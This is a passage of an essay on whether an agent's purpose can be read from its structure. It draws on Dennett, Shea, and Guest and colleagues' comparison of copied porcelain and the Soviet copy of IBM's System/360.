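Removing the names from the second version shows why. It takes Bob's behaviour, produces a number that falls as he grows more confident, and calls when the number is below a half. If the number is Alice's chance of winning, she is trying to lose. If it is her chance of *losing*, she wants to win and thinks that confident players are usually bluffing. The engineer can tell that this Alice watches Bob and ignores the cards, but not whether Alice wants to win or lose.

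Finding a written statement of the goal might not help either. Dennett points out that a sentence in the brain would be one more text to interpret. He once umpired a baseball game and signalled "out" with his thumb while shouting "safe", and afterwards he didn't know which he had meant. He suggests that a brain scan might have found both intentions written in the appropriate places.

The robot's structure could provide better evidence of its purpose if it included a learning circuit. Suppose that reaching the charger strengthens whichever connections led there, and falling into the pit weakens them. On Nicholas Shea's theory, charging becomes the robot's purpose once this process has shaped its behaviour. The engineer can see the circuit and reasonably infer what it has been strengthening. A defender of the backwards account could add another minus sign and say that the circuit strengthens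 failures. That is logically possible, but such a circuit would be strange for anyone to build or for evolution to preserve.

### From the same function to the same mechanism

Neuroscientists often reason in the opposite direction, inferring how a system works from what it does. In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue that this inference fails for computers and use two historical cases to explain why.

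The first is Chinese porcelain, which Europeans spent centuries trying to reproduce. They judged each attempt by its properties, such as whiteness and translucency. The more properties matched, the more confident they could be that they had made the same substance, and only about three recipes came close enough.

The second case is IBM's System/360. The Soviet Union and its allies worked on a copy, the Unified System, from 1967 and produced the first machine in 1971. The copy was meant to run IBM's programs, and it did, but some models were very different inside. The ES-1040 could queue up to six instructions and look ahead in the program, and it had a combination of features that no single IBM model had. Guest and colleagues define a copy as functionally equivalent to the original if it runs every program the original runs and gives the same outputs. Indefinitely many designs could meet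 that condition.

Guest and colleagues think that many cognitive scientists call the mind a computer but don't study it as one. These scientists treat each new correlation between an artificial network's activity and brain recordings as evidence that the network and the brain work in the same way. Guest and colleagues reply that two identical laptops can show unrelated pictures, while a laptop and a tiny single-board computer can play the same film.

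They are right that a shared function doesn't establish a shared mechanism, but wrong to call correlations irrelevant, because some measurements favour one mechanism over another. If a program takes twice as long to find a name when the list is twice as long, it is probably checking the entries one by one. Another program might be designed to produce the same delays, but we would need a reason to expect that.

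Having many possible mechanisms for one task doesn't make it harder to infer purpose from structure. Suppose a million circuits could steer a ship, a million others could sort letters, and none could do both. If we knew only the task, we would know very little about the circuit, but we could tell from the circuit which of the two tasks it could do. Dennett's argument depends only on inferring the task from the circuit, which fails when the same circuit could do both tasks.

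Complexity may also make the right purpose harder to find even when it leaves fewer candidates. The engineers behind the Unified System had IBM documents, some obtained legally and some by espionage. Guest and colleagues quote a 1989 remark by David Wellman that, as circuits shrink, microprocessors become harder to copy without knowing what their designers intended. Shannon drew a similar distinction for ciphers. Two ciphers may each have a unique solution after the same number of letters, but one may take far more work to solve.
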